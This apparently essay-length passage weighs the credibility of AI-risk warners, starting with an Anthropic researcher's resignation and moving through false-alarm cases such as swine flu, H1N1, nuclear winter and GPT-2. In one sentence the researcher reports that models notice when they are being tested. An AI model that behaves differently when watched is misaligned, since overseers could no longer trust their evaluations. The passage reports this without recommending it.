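In seven posts he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself. He insisted that AI developers sincerely thought their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that this was not a marketing stunt. He said many senior people spoke carefully to the press but expressed fear in private.

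TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) reports that Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake. In his view, people at Anthropic had, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He thought that preventing a catastrophe might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

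The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) put the figure at 169 million five days later, about 28 times the audience for Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024.

Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon within hours. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. He considered the risk from current models low. According to paddo, Amodei then said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building.

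Hubinger agreed with Coxon that the danger was serious and that their colleagues believed in it, but Hubinger's post did not confirm Coxon's date. Coxon wrote of the end of the decade, a little over three years away, while Hubinger's figure covered ten years.

### The attacks on his record and motives

Some of the first attacks were false. Marcus, who disagrees with Coxon about extinction, defended him against lies about how long he had worked at Anthropic and against a thread that called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Others described Coxon as an entry-level employee, which Marcus called absurd because Coxon had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI.

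Coxon had worked at Anthropic only briefly. He told Axios he had been there four months, but TechSpot dated his move to July, which would make it about two months at most. Either way, nearly all his experience came from OpenAI, so he could say more about OpenAI's culture than Anthropic's.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made a more considered attack in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He accepts that Coxon is technically able and that his fear seems heartfelt, but objects to the portrayal of Coxon as a programmer who became alarmed by his own work. In 2021, before joining OpenAI, Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change politics through technology. Goertzel also cites a report that Coxon received a scholarship of about $20,000 in 2022 from Good Ventures, a foundation that funds much of effective altruism, though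 he calls the exact figure online gossip.

Goertzel concludes that Coxon brought his beliefs with him into the industry, which in Eagly's terms is a charge of knowledge bias. The charge does weaken one part of Coxon's testimony, because someone who arrives afraid may interpret everything in that light, whereas someone who becomes afraid on the job has probably seen something frightening. But three years inside a company could also have reassured him, as familiarity often does, so his continued fear is still some evidence. Goertzel's own background is also relevant, since he has spent much of his career trying to build human-level AI.

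Two weeks after the resignation, the technology outlet Pirate Wires accused Coxon of hiding professional help. Relying on unnamed sources, it claimed that a public relations firm that represents prominent AI safety advocates was booking his interviews, although he had said he was not working with any outside organisation. SmokingJoe (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*, copied the claim to the conservative forum Free Republic. Smith (2026), in *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*, repeated it the next day on the conservative site RedState.

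Using a publicist is very weak evidence of insincerity, because a 27-year-old with a hundred million readers needs help handling inquiries. A false denial would matter more, because it would give listeners a reason to doubt his honesty on other subjects. A warner who has help or belongs to a movement usually does better to disclose this at the start, when it is a minor detail, than to let an opponent reveal it.

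Coxon's critics also had motives. The day before RedState's article, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that some of the president's supporters were trying to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism". Conservative critics were accusing Anthropic of spreading panic, while left-wing critics accused it of serving billionaires. Each group could discount the other's attack because of its suspected motives, as both did with the company's warnings.

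### Testimony and speculation

Marcus considers Coxon's testimony separately from his predictions, which is better than accepting or rejecting everything he wrote. Coxon had worked at both companies, so he could report what his colleagues believed and how they justified continuing. Hubinger's post supported this testimony, and Marcus says that OpenAI's chief scientist said something similar. Coxon also predicted how AI would affect the whole world, but Marcus sees little reason to think that AI researchers have special expertise on that question.

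Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He expected that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. Newspapers called him a whistleblower, but unlike an engineer who reports a falsified test, he disclosed no particular wrongdoing. He did tell Mills about some things he had observed directly, such as that models know when researchers are testing them and think about it.

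A listener can weigh any insider's claims by how much each rests on what the insider witnessed. Coxon's statement that his colleagues were afraid deserves a good deal of trust, because he was there and several of them confirmed it. His statement that the companies were acting irresponsibly combines what he saw with a judgement about what they owed the public. His date for a possible extinction deserves about as much weight as any other well-informed AI researcher's, and those researchers disagree widely.

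### The resignation as a costly signal

Coxon told Mills that Anthropic employees must stay for six months before they own any equity, and he left about two months short of that. He argued that he no longer stood to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Mills contrasts him with researchers who left other companies over safety after years of work, when they presumably already owned their shares.

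The timing of his departure is the best evidence that he was sincere. Someone who wanted fame and did not believe the warning could have waited two months, collected the shares and then posted the same words. If TechSpot's date for his arrival is right, the wait would have been roughly four months, which makes other explanations for his leaving a little more plausible.

How much Coxon gave up is unclear. Alexander writes that it was likely millions of dollars, but Mills gives no figure. Coxon also kept his equity in OpenAI, which could have given him a reason to exaggerate the power of AI, but the temporary ban he suggested would probably have hurt OpenAI badly.

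Resigning also brought Coxon rewards. He became famous, and according to Goertzel he told TIME that he hoped to do public work like that of Daniel Kokotajlo, who had earlier risked his own equity at OpenAI. A sacrifice is weak evidence of sincerity if the speaker expects to get more back. But Coxon could not have counted on 169 million views. Leike's resignation drew about six million by paddo's figures, which is a fairer guide to what Coxon could have expected.

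Coxon sacrificed more by resigning than by warning of the danger. Hubinger gave much the same warning while still working at Anthropic, and the chief executive largely agreed. Coxon's sacrifice therefore mainly supports the claim that he thought the companies were behaving irresponsibly. Hubinger shared his fear but evidently thought that staying was defensible.

A sacrifice can also raise a listener's estimate of the danger only so far. Suppose that a listener starts at 5% and, after hearing the warning, thinks there is a 60% chance that Coxon means it. She treats an insincere warning as no evidence at all, and a sincere one from someone like him as twice as likely if the danger is real. She is then at about 7.7%. Next she learns about the equity, which she thinks a sincere person would be ten times as likely to give up. She is now 94% sure that he means it, but her estimate of the danger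 rises only to about 9.2%. Even complete certainty about his sincerity would take her no higher than 9.5%, because the rest depends on his judgement. (The numbers are invented.)

Nobody appears to have tested how the resignation affected the public. The Quinnipiac poll came three weeks later, but it can't isolate the resignation's effect because news about rogue AI agents filled the same weeks. In that poll, 53% of Americans expected AI to do them more harm than good in daily life, little changed from March, but the question didn't cover catastrophic risk.

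Two informed critics, Goertzel and Marcus, accepted that the fear was genuine but questioned whether people like Coxon had good grounds for it. For them, the resignation seems to have resolved the suspicion of reporting bias but not the suspicion of knowledge bias. Partisan attackers still doubted his honesty.

### Josh Marshall's unreliable narrators

Josh Marshall, the founder of the left-leaning political news site Talking Points Memo, did not want to dismiss the danger. In the site's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, written two days after the resignation, he criticised AI sceptics on the left who reflexively called the warnings a trick. He was equally unimpressed by insiders who put a percentage on the chance of extinction, because he could not see where their numbers came from.

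By October Marshall was looking into the people behind the warnings. Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* describes an overlapping circle of effective altruists, rationalists (a community devoted to reasoning more accurately) and longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future. He observed that members of this circle were everywhere among both the people building AI and the people warning about it.

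In Talking Points Memo's *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators*, Marshall recalls a friend telling him that the danger might be real however strange the people warning of it were. The friend sent him a report by RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the US government. Marshall found its main recommendations sensible: check that new systems are safe before building or releasing them, and let accountable public institutions make the decisions. But the footnotes led overwhelmingly to the philosophers Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, to Eliezer Yudkowsky, and to institutes that had grown up around their ideas.

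Marshall considers these authors' values questionable and their thinking sloppy, so RAND's good reputation does not reassure him about a literature he already distrusts. He writes that he does not know who the reliable narrators are and that this leaves his own analysis incomplete, but he does not conclude that the danger is imaginary.

He calls the authors "weirdos", so his dislike is partly the kind that Hurford's advice about weirdness points is meant to prevent. The movement's reputation has also suffered because one of its best-known donors, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, was convicted of fraud. Neither fact affects whether an argument about AI is sound, but Marshall could not check every argument himself and had to decide whom to trust.

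For many years, so few people wrote about extinction from AI that a careful report on the subject had to cite them. RAND's footnotes therefore may not reflect bias in choosing sources, but that would not make the sources independent of each other.

### What independence would require

Alexander's main reply to the cynics is that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 10% or more. He also points to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of modern AI who began warning about it in 2023. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them and runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he isn't worried.

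This is a good answer to the charge of a corporate plot. LeCun's example also shows that someone with a financial interest in AI can as easily be calm about its risks as alarmed. On Eagly's account, Hinton and Bengio are especially persuasive because one would expect people to defend a field they had spent their lives building.

It is a less complete answer to Marshall. Academics who have never worked for a company may still have read Bostrom, and worried researchers may be more willing to fill in a survey about AI risk. Hubinger, whose agreement seemed to corroborate Coxon, worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic. Alexander is a leading rationalist writer and has written about AI's future with Kokotajlo. Independence from the companies and independence from the movement are separate requirements, and many of the best-known warners meet only the first.

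It can be hard to establish whether groups that warn about AI are independent of one another. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reports that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn about AI. Goertzel notes that Dustin Moskovitz, co-founder of Good Ventures, was an early investor in Anthropic. Shared funding does not prove that anyone changed a conclusion to please a donor, and Nolan describes an acrimonious split between Anthropic and the safety movement, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that someone is directing them both. But two groups can disagree about what to do while relying on the same arguments about the danger.

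Statisticians have a simple way to show what shared reliance costs. If *n* people each make an estimate, and the average correlation between any two people's errors is *r*, their combined estimate is about as accurate as that of this many independent people:

**effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)**

A correlation of 0 means that you can't predict one person's mistake from another's, and a correlation of 1 means that everybody makes the same mistake.

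| Number of authors | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand authors provide no more evidence than two independent ones. One competent outsider would add far more than hundreds of further authors from the same circle. Nobody has measured the correlation among people who write about AI risk, so Marshall cannot use the table to work out how far to discount them. The table applies equally to sceptics who all rely on the same few critics.

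Separate funding is the easiest part of independence to check, because donors and shareholdings often appear in public records. It is harder to check whether someone has separate evidence. An outsider who reads the existing literature and finds it convincing has usefully checked its logic but has added no new observations. A test of what AI systems do adds more, particularly if people who expected a different result helped to design it.

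People who investigate a risk must be free to report that the danger is small. If a researcher would lose her grant or her friends by finding nothing to worry about, readers learn little when she reports a danger. Readers also learn little when a company's safety team reports that the danger is small, because the team may lose influence if it finds too much.

Marshall accepted RAND's recommendations without needing any of this. He compared AI with munitions and nuclear power, which governments have never left to private experimenters, and decided that checking for safety first was common sense. A warner may persuade a reader like him more easily with that comparison than by defending the footnotes.

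## Warnings that do not come true

People who warn of a disaster can lose credibility when it doesn't happen, even if nobody doubts their motives. A scientist who correctly estimates the yearly risk of a disaster at 1% has a 74% chance of finishing a 30-year career without seeing it. If she never sees it, many of her neighbours will decide that she was wrong.

If someone warns that a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year and a rival puts the chance at 0.1%, 30 years without a disaster should shift a listener's odds towards the rival by a factor of only 1.3. A shift by a factor of ten would take more than 250 years without a disaster.

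### Disasters that somebody prevented

A warning that persuades people to act can also prevent evidence about whether it was right. Suppose one engineer says that a dam has a 50% chance of failing within ten years unless the town repairs it, and another says 1%. If the town does nothing and the dam holds, that is some evidence for the second engineer. If the town repairs the dam, both engineers expect it to hold, so ten safe years are no evidence about who was right, and taxpayers know what the repair cost but not whether it prevented a failure.

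In the 1990s programmers warned that the millennium bug would cause software that stored years as two digits to fail on 1 January 2000. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, little went wrong, and many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax. The repairers had found many real faults, which supports the warning. But countries that did much less, such as Italy, also had few failures. Some of the spending was therefore probably unnecessary, although those countries may have benefited from software that suppliers had already fixed for others.

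The best available substitutes for proof are records of what repairers found and comparisons with places that did less. Someone who expects people to heed her warning should ask them to keep such records from the start.

### Scoring a failed forecast

A failed forecast is easier to score when nobody has intervened. The odds formula used earlier for warnings also works for comparing forecasters. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 10% chance, another gives it 1%, and the event does not happen. The probabilities they gave to its not happening were 0.90 and 0.99, a ratio of about 0.91, so the first forecaster loses hardly any credibility. If she had said 95%, the ratio would be 0.05 to 0.99, or about 0.05, and a listener would have good reason to stop relying on her.

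In the next table, a listener starts out thinking the two forecasters are equally likely to have the better estimate. The last two columns give the listener's confidence in the forecaster with the higher estimate.

| Her forecast (rival says 1%) | Ratio if nothing happens | Confidence in her if nothing happens | Confidence in her if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 48% | 91% |
| 50% | 0.51 | 34% | 98% |
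| 95% | 0.05 | 5% | 99% |

About 31 failed warnings at 10%, each about a separate danger, would damage a forecaster's credibility as much as one failed warning at 95%. Raising a forecast from 10% to 95% also gains the forecaster very little if the event occurs. Someone who believes the probability is 10% therefore has a selfish reason, as well as an honest one, not to exaggerate it, though someone who believes it is 95% should still say so.

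A warning should therefore include a probability, a deadline and any condition, such as "if nobody repairs the dam". The speaker should also say that the disaster will probably not happen, and explain why a 10% chance is enough to justify acting. Otherwise listeners may remember only that the speaker predicted a disaster. Saying only that a disaster "could" happen avoids this risk, but it earns the speaker no credit because it fits every outcome.

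Evan Hubinger estimates a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. Ten years without that happening would be fairly weak evidence against his estimate. A dated scenario such as AI 2027 is easier to check, but readers may treat its date as a firm prediction. People who warn of extinction can't benefit from the last column of the table, but they can gain credibility by correctly forecasting smaller, earlier developments, such as what AI systems will be able to do next year.

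### How listeners respond to false alarms

Researchers have studied how false alarms affect listeners' behaviour. Much of the evidence comes from weather forecasting, where warnings are frequent. In 2008, three-quarters of US tornado warnings were false alarms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms had been more common, after allowing for other differences. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. That is a large effect, but areas with many false alarms may differ from others in ways the analysis missed.

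An experiment can rule out that explanation. In LeClerc and Joslyn's (2015) *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, students decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated before a freeze cost much more. Students who had received more false alarms from a computer adviser followed its advice less and made worse decisions. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* describes the effect as moderate and reports 354 participants. Cutting false alarms below a medium rate did not clearly help, but telling students the probability of a freeze improved both their compliance and their decisions.

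In a similar game, firm advice to take precautions was especially vulnerable to false alarms. Forecasts that gave both a probability and a recommendation kept most of the benefits of each, so a warner can give both.

Other studies have found little or no harm from false alarms. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter interviewed South Carolina residents after two hurricanes in 1996 had threatened their coast and then struck elsewhere. The first false alarm had little influence on whether people evacuated for the second storm. In 2019 JooYoung Lim and colleagues reported surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. A county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether its residents took shelter, and residents' beliefs about the rate were unrelated to the actual rate.

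That last result is hard to reconcile with Simmons and Sutter's explanation, because people are unlikely to react to a false-alarm rate they have not noticed. But the surveys recorded what people said they did, while Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries. The studies suggest that false alarms sometimes reduce compliance, but less reliably than the story of the boy who cried wolf implies.

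A false alarm about a catastrophic risk may cause more resentment than a false tornado warning, because sheltering takes a few minutes, while vaccinating a country or halting an industry is far more expensive. The public also hears too few catastrophic warnings to learn how often a speaker is wrong, and may judge her by a single famous failure.

### Whether admitting uncertainty lowers trust

Many experts leave out the probability because they fear that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people that tested whether this fear is justified. In the first, participants read about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. Others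 also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or read that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

Across the four online experiments, the vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in its source by 0.21. A numerical range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 and had almost no effect on trust in the source. A randomly chosen reader who had not seen the range would have only about a 51% chance of trusting the source more than a randomly chosen reader who had. The fifth experiment, with 1,531 readers of a live BBC News article, found no detectable loss of trust. People's attitudes to immigration did not change how they reacted to uncertainty about migration figures.

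These experiments concerned present or past facts, not forecasts. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) extended the work to COVID-19, beginning with 10,519 people in several countries. Numerical ranges again had little effect on trust, including when the figures were forecasts, but vague statements of uncertainty could reduce it.

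A range around next week's case count is very different from a 2% to 20% chance of catastrophe. Van der Bles and colleagues found that doubling the width of a range made little difference, but readers may not have known whether the range was wide. Still, the evidence suggests that a speaker who gives a number for her uncertainty will lose less trust than one who says vaguely that nobody can be sure.

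### Swine flu in 1976

American officials described the risk of swine flu in vague terms in 1976. That winter a new influenza virus infected more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. It resembled the virus of the 1918 pandemic, and most people under 50 had no immunity to it. The government's vaccine advisers met on 10 March. According to Neustadt and Fineberg's *Sencer Decides*, part of a study that the next health secretary commissioned, most advisers privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but none argued for a figure at the meeting.

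David Sencer, director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), then wrote a memo calling widespread swine flu "a strong possibility". *Cooper Endorses*, another chapter of the study, reports that the health secretary, David Mathews, asked for the probability and was told it was "unknown". On 15 March Mathews told the budget director that projections showed the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976", although five days earlier the odds against a pandemic had been put at 4 to 1 or higher.

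The government vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks, but the pandemic never came. Doctors then found more cases than expected of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, among vaccinated people. The risk of death was about one in two million, but with no pandemic to protect people from, officials stopped the programme in December. The new health secretary dismissed Sencer in February.

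An adviser who had publicly put the risk of a pandemic at 20% would have lost little credibility compared with one who had said 2%, because they would have given the actual outcome, no pandemic, probabilities of 80% and 98%. The exaggeration was probably also unnecessary. Mathews later said that no politician could have told voters after a deadly pandemic that the government had done nothing because the risk was only "two or five percent".

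A stated probability would also have made it easier to change course. One adviser, Russell Alexander, had asked what evidence would make the government store the vaccine instead of injecting it, but nobody answered. Neustadt and Fineberg report in *Reflections* that Sencer and his superior were proud of refusing to give numbers. Many doctors thought it unprofessional to put a number on a judgement they could not call scientific.

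Sencer and Millar (2006) defend the programme in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, arguing that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to underreact. They put the direct cost at $137 million, which is tiny compared with the cost of a pandemic. They also say the CDC deliberately played down the comparison with 1918, although Sencer's memo gave the 1918 death toll among its opening facts. They accept that the decision to begin vaccinating on the evidence from Fort Dix is open to serious question.

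A television reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that the CDC had been almost the last federal agency journalists trusted. The two predicted that critics would accuse the CDC of crying wolf when it next proposed something new in preventive medicine. Neither they nor the reporter had measured public trust, so it is uncertain how much the CDC lost. In 1978 the government proposed a far more modest programme against another flu strain, but fear of lawsuits was also a reason for that.

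### The World Health Organization and the 2009 pandemic

The 2009 pandemic was milder than many people had feared. Since the late 1990s public health officials had been preparing for bird flu, which killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. The World Health Organization (WHO) had told the public to expect many deaths from a new pandemic. In the spring of 2009 a different virus, H1N1, spread from Mexico. The first reports were alarming. In one Mexican study of 58 critically ill patients, 41% died.

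WHO declared a pandemic on 11 June. Its formal criteria were based on how far a virus had spread, not how severe it was. Anyone who associated "pandemic" with 1918 therefore heard a much stronger warning than the criteria justified. *Pandemic Preparedness and Response* (Fineberg, 2014) cites estimates of about 106,000 to 396,000 deaths worldwide, similar to a fairly mild year of seasonal flu. The virus killed many more children and young adults than seasonal flu usually does, so its victims lost more years of life.

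European governments had bought large quantities of vaccine, some under contracts that took effect when WHO declared a pandemic. WHO kept the names of its emergency advisers secret, which encouraged people to suspect that drug companies had influenced them. At a Council of Europe hearing, Keiji Fukuda, WHO's senior flu adviser, denied any improper influence (UN News, *Senior UN health official refutes accusations of inflating risk of H1N1 flu*, 2010). The council's rapporteur, Flynn (2010), was not satisfied, and wrote in *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* that WHO had "vastly overrated" the danger and that the public might ignore its advice in a worse pandemic.

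Fineberg, who had studied the 1976 programme with Neustadt, chaired the international review of WHO's response. The review found no evidence of improper influence, and Fineberg points out that WHO waited to declare a pandemic until the spread of the virus was beyond dispute. But he thinks WHO made unfounded accusations harder to rebut by refusing to acknowledge legitimate criticisms, such as those of its secrecy and its inconsistent descriptions of a pandemic.

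The criticism may have made WHO itself more hesitant. Ebola began spreading in West Africa around the end of 2013, but WHO did not declare an emergency until 8 August 2014. The Canadian medical journal CMAJ describes the organisation as "smarting" from the accusation that it had been alarmist about H1N1. If the criticism did make WHO hesitate, a false alarm can do harm even when the public would have listened to the next warning, because it can make the people responsible for giving that warning afraid to do so.

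The delay has other explanations. WHO had cut its epidemic staff after 2009, and its African office had lost many employees. The Christian Science Monitor's *Report slams WHO for slow Ebola response* attributes the delay to bureaucracy and too much deference to governments, and describes evidence that officials feared West African leaders would take a declaration as a hostile act. Memories of H1N1 may have contributed, but nobody can separate their effect from the other causes.

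### Carl Sagan and the oil fires

In 1983 Carl Sagan, the astronomer who presented the television series *Cosmos*, and four colleagues calculated that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could block enough sunlight to cause freezing temperatures in summer. They called this nuclear winter. Only a nuclear war could test their prediction. Sagan published the warning in *Parade*, a magazine with millions of American readers, before the paper appeared in *Science*, and some scientists thought he was putting publicity first.

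In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a more detailed model and found much milder cooling, though still enough to threaten harvests. Studies since 2007 have again predicted severe and lasting cooling. Researchers still disagree about how much smoke burning cities would produce and how high it would rise.

The Gulf War seemed to offer a small test. In January 1991, before Iraqi troops had lit most of the oil fires in Kuwait, Sagan warned on television that the smoke could disrupt farming across South Asia. He compared its possible effects to those of the 1815 Tambora eruption, which caused a "year without a summer". The troops set fire to more than 600 wells. The smoke darkened the sky at noon and cooled the Gulf by several degrees, but little of it reached the stratosphere, and it did not disrupt Asia's harvests.

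Sagan's 1991 forecast about the Kuwait oil fires was wrong, but the fires were only a partial test of nuclear winter. Hundreds of separate oil fires may lift smoke less effectively than one enormous city fire. In 2017, smoke from Canadian forest fires did reach the stratosphere, where sunlight warmed it and lifted it higher, as nuclear winter models assume. The oil fires are therefore better evidence about Sagan's judgement in 1991 than about the climate after a nuclear war.

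Sagan listed the forecast among his own mistakes in *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995), but his critics continued to cite it. In a 2003 lecture, the novelist Michael Crichton gave nuclear winter and the oil fires as reasons to distrust warnings about global warming, although those warnings rest on different evidence.

In 1992 the US National Academy of Sciences considered Sagan for membership, but a member challenged his nomination and he did not get the two-thirds majority he needed. Although the vote came only a year after the oil fires, opponents mainly complained that his research did not match his fame. His supporters suspected envy of a popular scientist. In 1994 the academy gave him its Public Welfare Medal for his work with the public.

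### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

The best-known supposed false alarm in AI concerns GPT-2, a program that continued whatever text a user gave it. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one to produce fake news, spam and abuse. The company described this decision as an experiment, but many headlines sounded far more certain, saying that OpenAI had built an AI "too dangerous to release".

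OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduates of Brown University had published their own copy of the full model. From the beginning, some AI researchers had accused OpenAI of seeking publicity.

Critics still bring up GPT-2 when a company says a new model is too dangerous for general release. GPT-2 was weak by current standards, and they argue that an industry alarmed by it will be alarmed by anything. Some also note that Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, was one of its creators, so they see the same people repeating a warning.

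Defenders reply that OpenAI foresaw the right kinds of harm. By May 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had found more than 1,200 unreliable sites filled with AI-written articles, and criminals were using newer models to write fraudulent emails. Defenders also say the nine-month delay did little harm and gave researchers time to study the risks. One team found that 72% of readers in one group considered GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles.

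OpenAI eventually released GPT-2, so its precaution got a partial test, which most precautions do not. Little serious misuse of the model came to light afterwards, so the critics are probably right that it was not very dangerous. The later misuse of stronger models supports the defenders' claim that the technology would eventually cause harm. OpenAI never said how likely serious misuse of GPT-2 was or when it expected it to happen, so nobody can properly score its warning.

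## Shared identity and the choice of messenger

A warning can be more persuasive when it comes from an in-group messenger, someone the audience sees as one of its own by party, faith, profession or place. Bob Inglis, a Republican from South Carolina, entered Congress in the 1990s knowing nothing about climate change except that Al Gore, a Democrat, wanted action on it. "That was the end of the inquiry for me," he recalled in The Christian Science Monitor's *GOP group aims to educate fellow Republicans on climate change*. Trips to Antarctica and the Great Barrier Reef helped change his mind. He came out in favour of a carbon tax and lost his party's primary in 2010.

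### Why people take cues from their own side

Inglis's original shortcut was reasonable. Someone who has no time to study climate models can still ask who supports a policy and whether those people usually want what he wants. He will sometimes be wrong, but he saves a lot of effort on subjects he knows little about.

Reddinger, Levine and Charness (2022), in *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?*, explain how shared identity could affect both what people believe and what they want. People may trust an expert's goodwill more if the expert resembles them. They may also copy respected members of their group to keep their own standing in it. The townspeople in the earlier example, who doubted that the nuclear engineer cared about them, would probably doubt it less if she had grown up in the town and her brother worked at the plant.

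Agreeing with a warning can also have a social cost. If only the other party's politicians talk about a danger, a person who takes it seriously may seem to her friends to have changed sides. According to the review *Vaccine communication*, the decision to get vaccinated against COVID-19 became in some places a way of showing one's politics. A warning from a respected member of the group lowers this cost because it shows that a loyal member can hold the belief. In one experiment, Republicans were more supportive of a climate ballot proposal when Republican leaders endorsed it, partly because they then believed other Republicans supported it too.

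Messengers from the listeners' own group have a further advantage when that group usually rejects the warning. Like Ben's rare warnings, a call for climate action is more informative from a Republican leader than from a Democratic one, because listeners expect it from a Democrat. This advantage shrinks as more Republican leaders join in, but each one makes it socially easier for the next listener to agree.

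Cues from the opposing political party can reduce support for a policy. In *‘The Green New Deal’ as partisan cue*, McConnell measured support for a package of climate and economic policies among 1,203 people in the rural western United States. Calling the package the Green New Deal, a name associated with Democrats, reduced support by 9.1 percentage points.

### Climate warnings from Republicans and military leaders

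In *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019) tested two climate appeals on 1,850 Americans in July 2018, changing the source of each but not its content. Each appeal was attributed to climate scientists, military leaders, Republican leaders or Democratic leaders, or had no named source. Both called for more renewable energy, but one described floods, droughts and wildfires, while the other described migration and wars over land or water as threats to national security.

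Readers were more likely to see climate change as a threat to national security when an appeal came from military leaders, whichever version of the appeal they read. But support for renewable energy laws did not rise when military leaders stressed national security.

Republican participants took the environmental threat more seriously when Republican leaders described it. When those leaders stressed national security instead, Republicans' suspicion that politics drives climate research fell by nearly one point on a seven-point scale. When Democratic leaders made the environmental appeal, Republicans became more suspicious of the research and more inclined to call climate change a hoax.

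Climate scientists were no more persuasive than an unnamed source when they wrote about the environment. When they wrote about national security, readers became less sure that climate change was happening. Readers may have felt that the scientists were writing outside their field, although military leaders who wrote about the environment did not cause a similar drop.

The individual results are shaky. For each of seven beliefs, Bolsen and colleagues compared eight combinations of source and message with an appeal from no named source, for a total of 56 comparisons. In the full sample, they report 13 differences at the 10% significance level, where chance alone would produce five or six. Some of the effects are probably real, but it is hard to know which. The paper also gives few effect sizes. If a third of the participants were Republicans, only about 60 Republicans read each version.

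Matthew Goldberg and colleagues at Yale University tested the idea outside the laboratory in a study published in 2021. According to The Journalist's Resource, they randomly chose zip codes in two politically competitive congressional districts, one near St Louis and one near Atlanta, and showed online videos there for a month in the summer of 2019. The speakers were Inglis, the retired Air Force general Ron Keys, the evangelical climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe, and Jerry Taylor, a Republican who ran a think tank. Keys said that rising seas were affecting at least 19 military bases.

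After the campaign, the team surveyed 1,600 people, half of them in areas that had received the videos. Residents of those areas had seen about seven videos on average. The table gives the share who agreed with each statement.

| Statement | Republicans, no videos | Republicans, videos | Democrats, no videos | Democrats, videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming is real | 33% | 40% | 87% | 93% |
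| Humans cause it | 19% | 29% | 76% | 85% |
| It will harm future generations | 25% | 41% | Not given | Not given |

The survey included 540 Republicans, or roughly 270 in each group. With groups that small, the seven-point difference on whether warming is real could easily be due to chance, but the 16-point difference on future generations probably isn't.

Shared identity may not explain much of the gain. On the two statements with figures for both parties, Democrats moved almost as much as Republicans, despite having much less room to rise. If the videos worked mainly because conservatives trusted the speakers, Republicans should have moved considerably more. No participants heard the same facts from a liberal or unknown narrator, so the study cannot separate the effect of the speakers from the effect of what they said. It also did not measure how long the changes lasted.

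### Donald Trump's endorsement of COVID-19 vaccines

Republicans were unusually reluctant to take the COVID-19 vaccines, even though Donald Trump's administration had helped develop them. Several teams therefore tested whether his endorsement could persuade Republicans to get vaccinated.

In *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters*, Robertson, Bentele and colleagues (2021) recruited 387 Trump supporters who were not fully vaccinated. Some watched Trump recommend the vaccine on Fox News, some heard former CDC director Tom Frieden give five facts about it, and the rest saw no video. Of those who saw no video, 35% said they would refuse the vaccine, compared with 34% of those who heard Frieden and 24% of those who watched Trump.

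Trump's video raised the odds of answering "yes" rather than "no" by an estimated 85%. But fewer than 150 people watched it, and the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 240%. The two videos also differed in content, since Trump took credit for the vaccine and spoke about freedom.

The result contradicted a well-publicised focus group of Republicans, who had liked Frieden's facts and said Trump would not persuade them. People may be poor judges of who can change their minds, so whom conservatives in focus groups say they would trust on AI may not predict who would persuade them.

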